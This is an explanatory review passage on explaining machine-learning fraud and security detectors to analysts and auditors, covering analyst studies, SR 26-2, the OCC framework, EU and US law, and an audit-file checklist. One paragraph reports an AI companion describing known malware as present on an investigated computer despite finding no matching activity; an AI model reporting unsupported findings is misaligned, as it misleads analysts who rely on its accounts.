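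Rajhans does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right, so it is hard to tell whether people judged the alerts better or just followed the AI more often. If the recommendations were usually right, any display that increased trust would also have increased accuracy. The less experienced participants tended to accept written rationales uncritically, which would help them in such a test and hurt them when the AI was wrong. Planting mistakes, as Bono did, would separate better judgment from greater reliance on the AI. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the resulting design advice as preliminary because the study was small and simulated.

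It makes sense to keep rationales optional until someone repeats this test with real alerts. Analysts can then skip them for easy cases, and the organisation can record whether those who open a rationale make better decisions.

### What analysts ask for instead

Analysts often want help investigating an event more than they want an explanation of the model. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* and showed them example explanations. Ten wanted to use explanations to check whether a model was right, and nine to understand what had happened. Lists of important features could serve both purposes. Confidence scores helped practitioners decide which alerts to handle first, but nobody thought the scores would help them understand an attack.

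Practitioners particularly liked the idea of seeing similar past cases, because they could compare a new alert with one they already understood. Finding that the model had treated two similar cases differently could also reveal a mistake or an attack that everyone had missed. They wanted recent examples from their own organisation, and one suggested using the last 90 to 120 days. Another wanted to know how experienced colleagues had handled the same kind of alert.

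They also asked for next steps, such as which addresses to block. Recommending actions is riskier than describing the event, because a wrong instruction can do damage and the advice might contradict approved procedures that some teams already have. Others feared that explanations would overload them or lead them to dismiss a real attack.

Most of the practitioners saw false alarms as a bigger obstacle to using machine learning than a lack of explanations. They did not always find written rules easier to understand, especially when the rules were complicated or written by someone else. An analyst who receives alerts from a feature-based model may therefore struggle to understand it, even if its developer can.

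Breaking a risk score down by data source may help investigators decide where to start. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes investigators who received only a risk score and did not know whether to begin with the browser, the internet address or the user's actions. The developers added a separate score for each data source but did not compare investigations with and without these scores, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites research suggesting that such information is most useful when it fits into the tools and steps analysts already use.

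*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to examine for a network alert, such as packet counts or the content of the traffic. It uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack, but does not recommend an answer. With the assistant, 13 people without professional experience were 21% more accurate and 24% faster. The assistant had learned from simulated analysts. The test also combined the suggestions with the SHAP display, so we don't know which of them helped. Professionals who already know where to look might gain less.

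The best evidence of how analysts use such help comes from a university's security operations centre, where Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked for 14 months. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes the AI companion they built there, which looks up the relevant records and drafts a report for each alert. In roughly the first four weeks after they offered it to colleagues, it handled only three of their tickets (individual alerts to investigate). Analysts did not want to rely on its text, even when it was correct, because they would have had to repeat the searches to check it.

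The team then made the companion attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts used it for another 105 tickets over the next nine weeks and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those tickets. A screenshot is easier to trust than a sentence because the language model cannot invent it. Three tickets are too few for a reliable comparison, and the team made other changes during the same period, but analysts had already been attaching screenshots to their own reports to make them easier to trust.

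Analysts kept at least part of the companion's text in 91% of the 108 tickets, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. Of the 40 alerts that the companion called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those involved a kind of network tunnel that students often set up. The analysts knew this from experience, but none of the companion's tools contained that information. A link to earlier tickets of the same kind could have provided it.

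The study involved six experienced analysts, who chose which tickets to give the companion. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, compared with their own estimates of how long each takes by hand. The study did not independently check whether the analysts' decisions were right.

Screenshots also can't prevent every mistake. One alert mentioned known malware only as background. The companion looked it up and reported it as if it were on the computer under investigation, even though it had found no matching activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Even a genuine screenshot of the companion's search would not have shown that the computer was infected.

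## Giving auditors evidence about the model

An auditor wants to know whether the model is sound and whether the organisation controls it. A model is sound if it works for reasons that will still hold on new cases. The organisation controls it if someone approved the threshold, tracks the errors and knows which version is running. A screenshot can help an analyst decide whether one alert is real, but it gives an auditor almost no evidence about the model that raised the alert.

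A set of well-explained alerts is weak evidence about a model. A model that relies on a shortcut can correctly classify every case an auditor samples, and even a sound, well-controlled model will miss some frauds.

### The American guidance for banks

The main reference for large banks in the United States is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaced the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

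The agencies ask banks to match their checks on a model to its risk. A model's inherent risk grows with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. Its materiality depends on how much business relies on its output and what the bank uses it for. The same CatBoost model could therefore need light checks when it sorts reported emails for a reviewer and strict ones when it blocks payments.

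Validation has three parts. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, ongoing monitoring checks whether performance holds up as customers and products change, and a review of conceptual soundness checks whether the design makes sense. For some older models, a reviewer can examine the economic theory behind the equations. No such theory explains why 545 trees split where they do, and the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models.

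SR 26-2 doesn't require a model to be interpretable, which matters to anyone choosing between trees and transformers. A bank could apparently support a black box by comparing its performance with that of simpler models on the same cases, which is close to what Rudin proposed.

In a bank, validators usually test the model, not internal auditors. The agencies expect "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. Internal auditors then check whether the validation is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. They generally don't repeat the validation, so they need the validators' evidence in a form they can check.

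SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually many or complex models.

### Three detectors under the same guidance

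A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or take actions), which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The agencies don't apply these definitions to particular fraud detectors, so parts of this table are inference.

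| Detector | Covered by SR 26-2? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rule, such as "flag new senders who mention bank details" | No | Stated exclusion |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Yes | Inference, but a safe one from the definition of a model |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned to give a fraud score | Probably | Inference: it writes no text, but the guidance doesn't define "generative" |
| Prompted language model that writes a verdict and reasons | No | Stated exclusion of generative AI |
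| Language model that answers questions, with a logistic regression to weigh the answers | Partly | Inference: the regression fits the definition, the language model may not |

A model's readability doesn't determine whether the guidance covers it. It is hard to tell whether the guidance covers Rudin's five-line scorecard, because adding up the points is simple arithmetic but a statistical method chose them. A detector like the one Dugan and colleagues built is also borderline, because it runs a generative model but only to obtain internal numbers for a regression.

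A bank that replaces boosted trees with a prompted language model would thus move the same job outside the guidance, though missed frauds would cost just as much. But the agencies write that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. The obvious starting point is to give the language model the tests that the trees had to pass.

The guidance gives no general reason to prefer either boosted trees or a fine-tuned DistilBERT. Trees with named features are easier to support with interpretability measures, but DistilBERT may have better benchmark results.

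### Later action by the agencies

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the guidance to national banks, the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned.

By June, regulators were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so this playbook probably matters more to many small banks than SR 26-2 does.

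On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework lists fraud detection among the uses of AI. According to a footnote, the principles of the April guidance apply to non-generative, non-agentic systems, while the new framework applies more to generative and agentic ones. Examiners therefore now have a framework that covers prompted fraud detectors at national banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that it creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks.

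The OCC suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of its failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a crude rule that blocks payments could deserve more scrutiny than a language model that writes notes for an analyst, even though the April guidance excludes such rules.

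The framework also points to problems with prompted detectors that boosted trees mostly avoid. Morrison Foerster mention non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and reliance on outside models that change continuously. Data governance may need to cover prompts, outputs and embeddings as well as the original data.

### When people have a right to reasons

Supervisory guidance concerns the bank and its examiners. Other laws give rights to the person affected by a decision, and those rights depend heavily on whether the organisation blocked a suspected fraud or refused credit.

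The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists these systems, includes those that assess people's creditworthiness or credit scores, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to read the list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the list's meaning. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the guidelines limit the exception to systems whose main intended purpose is detecting fraud, and checks for money laundering don't qualify.

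A system that screens for money laundering usually doesn't assess creditworthiness, so it falls outside the list's entry on creditworthiness and needs no exception. The same should be true of an email filter. A lender's model that produces one score for both default and fraud is harder to classify. Splitting it into two systems with different purposes would make the fraud part easier to classify.

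The law firm William Fry notes that the entry on risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance has no matching exception for fraud detection, so a pricing system stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud.

The Act also exempts from high-risk status listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. This profiling rule applies only to listed systems, so profiling customers doesn't by itself make a fraud detector high-risk.

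None of the duties for listed systems apply until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force in July 2026 after delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities.

EU data-protection law already applies, and it has no general exception for fraud. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise them. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person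 can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Whether Article 22 covers a fraud block depends partly on its effects. Declining one purchase probably doesn't affect a customer significantly, but freezing the account that receives their wages probably does. Article 22 can also apply when a human is involved in the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same argument could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks, or to a bank whose analysts nearly always accept the score. Bono's trial suggests that this habit is easy to acquire.

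Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

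That suggestion is easier to follow when a model uses named features. A bank can rerun its tree-based model with an older account or a smaller payment and report what changes. It can also rerun DistilBERT on a reworded message, but telling a customer "you would have passed if you had written 'settle' instead of 'pay'" describes the model without helping the customer much. A SHAP list may not be enough on its own for either model, because it doesn't directly show what change would have altered the decision. These are inferences from the judgment, which concerned credit, not fraud.

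Companies also can't refuse an explanation just by calling the model a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. A bank worried that an explanation could help criminals would presumably have to make its case in a similar way. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in November 2025, so organisations should check the current wording.

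American credit law is more specific about the reasons a lender must give, but requires them in fewer situations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough, and saying that a fraud model flagged the applicant probably isn't either.

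The official commentary on Regulation B gives two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. SHAP users make the same choice when they select background data, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The lender must also state only factors it actually used. A written rationale from a prompted language model is risky here because it may leave out what changed the verdict.

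Regulation B generally doesn't count refusing to authorise a single purchase on an existing account as an adverse action, so a declined card payment needs no adverse action notice. This table gives an interpretation of how the rules apply to four invented cases. Details of a real case could change the answers.

| Event | High-risk under the AI Act? | GDPR rules on automated decisions? | Reasons required by US credit law? |
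| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A filter quarantines a supplier's email | No | Unlikely | No |
| A bank declines one credit-card purchase | No | Only if the effect is serious | Generally no |
| A bank closes one customer's credit-card account over suspected fraud | No, if the system only detects fraud | Probably, if nobody really reviews it | Probably |
| A lender refuses a loan because of a fraud score | No, if the system only detects fraud | Probably, if nobody really reviews it | Yes |

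### A shortcut in simulated payments

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, built a system meant to leave an auditable record, which Sharma defines as one that lets someone reconstruct which scores, evidence and rules led to an outcome. XGBoost scored each payment and TreeSHAP explained the score. A language model then reviewed uncertain cases with a fixed set of tools.

The most useful finding for auditors, which Sharma made before any of this was running, was that the first model's near-perfect score came from the sender's account balance. The data came from PaySim, a simulator of mobile-money payments, and contained 6,362,620 transactions, of which 8,213 were fraudulent. The model's average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, was 0.998 out of 1. In 99.45% of frauds, the balance before and after the payment differed by almost exactly the amount paid.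 The same was true of only 21.3% of legitimate payments.

That is the opposite of what a fraud investigator might expect, and it most likely comes from how the simulator writes its records. The cue is also weak on its own. A rule that flagged every payment whose figures added up would catch nearly all the fraud but would also flag about 1.35 million legitimate payments, for a precision of 0.6%. The trees must have combined the cue with other columns to get close to a perfect score.

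Deleting the column that measured the discrepancy did not solve the problem, because the trees could recalculate it from the sender's two balances and the amount. Sharma therefore removed both balances, and average precision fell to 0.768. Tan and colleagues also used PaySim to compare language models with XGBoost and TabM, so the same shortcut could have raised their PaySim scores if their inputs included those balances.

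This problem was found through a result that looked too good, followed by a check of how the balance discrepancy behaved in each class. Good documentation alone would not have caught it, because the columns had clear names and the formula was simple. A SHAP list would probably have put the discrepancy near the top, where a reader could easily have taken it for a sensible sign of fraud.

Sharma then added features from the network of payments, such as how many different people had sent money to an account. These features did not help on the full test set, where average precision was 0.761. In a separate experiment, Sharma planted 40 simulated fraud rings, each with five accounts and six transfers. The model with network features caught all 39 ring payments in the test set, while the model without them caught 30. This advantage may shrink in real use, because payments from one ring could be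 in both training and test data, and because the counts came from the complete network, which includes payments made after the one being scored.

The review by a language model slightly reduced accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B could look up the transaction, the score with its five largest SHAP values, the accounts' connections and the distance to similar past cases. On 60 uncertain cases, half of them fraudulent, it was right 39 times. Flagging every case that scored at least 0.5 was right 43 times. The two methods disagreed on eight cases, and the language model was wrong in six of them. Eight disagreements are too few to show a real difference (McNemar's χ² is about 1.1), but the results give no reason to add the review.

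In all eight cases, the language model overruled a fraud score because the payment was closer to a known legitimate case than to a known fraud. One was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 in the simulated currency, with a fraud score of 0.677. The receiving account had taken money from nine senders, which the model's output said could be suspicious. The model still cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate example was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraud was at 0.072. If the pool of legitimate examples was larger than the pool of frauds, its nearest member would tend to be closer for that reason alone.

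The stored transcript shows exactly where this reasoning went wrong, which is useful to an auditor. But each of the six mistakes came with a coherent rationale, so a reviewer who judged the system by its reasons would have overrated it. Sharma did not test whether analysts or auditors worked better with the transcripts.

### What belongs in the audit file

SR 26-2 doesn't prescribe a set of documents. The eight items here cover its main concerns and the faults found in published fraud studies, and are listed in the order an auditor would need them. The comparisons are judgments based on how the models work, since no study has timed auditors using such files.

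| Item | Fine-tuned transformer, compared with trees | Prompted language model, compared with trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Data lineage | Harder | Much harder |
| 2. Feature definitions | Shorter, but less informative | Shorter, but less informative |
| 3. Simple baseline | Equally easy | Equally easy |
| 4. Shifted tests | Equally easy, with more computing | Harder |
| 5. Global attributions | Harder | Harder |
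| 6. Threshold record | Equally easy | Harder if the model gives only a label |
| 7. Version log | Equally easy | Depends on who runs the model |
| 8. Replay of a past decision | About as easy | Sometimes impossible |

Data lineage records where each case came from, its date, who labelled it and what the cleaning removed. For Adjei and Ayivor's data, a one-page record would show that all the legitimate emails came from Enron and all the fraudulent ones from GPT-4. A transformer's labelled cases are as easy to document as those for a tree-based model, but its pretraining data is harder to document. DistilBERT's developers name its sources, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, but nobody can trace a fraud score back to particular sentences in them. Vendors of large language models often disclose much less about their training data.

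Feature definitions give the formula for each column, the system it comes from and what a blank means. They should also state whether the value was available when the model made its prediction. Sharma's count of senders would fail that test because it included later payments. For DistilBERT, this part of the file covers the cleaning steps, how text is split into tokens and the 512-token limit. It takes less time to write, but tells an auditor little about what affects the network's output.

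The simple baseline takes the least work to produce, whatever kind of model is under review, and may be the most revealing item. It reports how a logistic regression, a short rule or the existing system performs on the same cases at the same false-positive rate. Such comparisons showed that Sharma's language model added nothing to a fixed threshold and that Adjei and Ayivor's emails could be classified almost as well without a transformer.

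Shifted tests use later mail, mail from new sources and altered messages. The file should include failed tests. It should also state where the legitimate messages came from, because old legitimate mail can hide a rise in false alarms. The same test sets work for trees and transformers, though retraining a transformer several times takes more computation. A prompted model may have been trained on a public email archive, so the safest test uses private messages written after the model's release.

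Global attributions summarise which inputs matter across many cases, usually as the average size of each feature's SHAP value. In Sharma's network model, this average was 0.40 for the number of different senders and at most 0.013 for each of the 64 columns holding account embeddings. Together, those 64 columns could still total as much as 0.83, so an auditor should ask for the combined effect of related columns before dismissing them.

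For a transformer, a table of average word effects would be long and often misleading, since "account" can raise the score of one email and lower that of another. Auditors would learn more from a report of how the scores change when, for example, every sum of money is removed from the test set. The sparse features that Dugan and colleagues tested could eventually provide a proper list of inputs.

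The threshold record includes the cutoff, its date, who approved it, and the costs, review capacity, scores and legitimate cases used to set it. Adjei and Ayivor report conflicting error counts for CatBoost, and such a record would show which scores produced each count.

The record should also explain what a score means. Sharma gave each fraud about 774 times the weight of a legitimate payment in training, to compensate for the rarity of fraud. Among the 103,165 test payments scored between 0.2 and 0.8, only 184 (0.18%) were fraudulent. Someone who read those scores as probabilities would expect at least 20,000 frauds. Elkan's correction for base rates turns a score of 0.5 from this model into a probability of about 0.13%. The same problem can arise with a transformer, and explaining the scores in its record would prevent it.

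The version log records which model file, cleaning code, feature code, software versions and threshold were used together, because a change to any of them can change the alerts. For a fine-tuned DistilBERT, the only addition is the token list. For a prompted model, the log should also include the exact prompt, since a few extra lines can change how much fraud the model catches, as they did with Grok-3. If a vendor runs the model, the organisation needs a fixed version name and notice before the vendor retires that version. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code and data, but they still expect banks to validate the vendor models that the guidance covers.

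The last item is a replay, in which the auditor picks a past decision, preferably without warning the model's owners, and has them reproduce the score. With trees, the usual obstacle is that the inputs have changed. "Messages received from this address" may have been 0 on the day of the alert and 40 now, so the organisation has to store the values the model received at the time. A transformer that takes only text can be easier to replay, if privacy rules allowed the organisation to keep the email. Its score may differ in the last decimal places on another processor, but this matters only for cases very close to the threshold.

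A prompted language model may give different answers to the same prompt. An organisation that keeps its own copy of an open model can at least repeat the request many times and report how often the verdict changes. If a vendor has withdrawn the version that made the decision, the auditor can read the stored transcript but cannot rerun the model.
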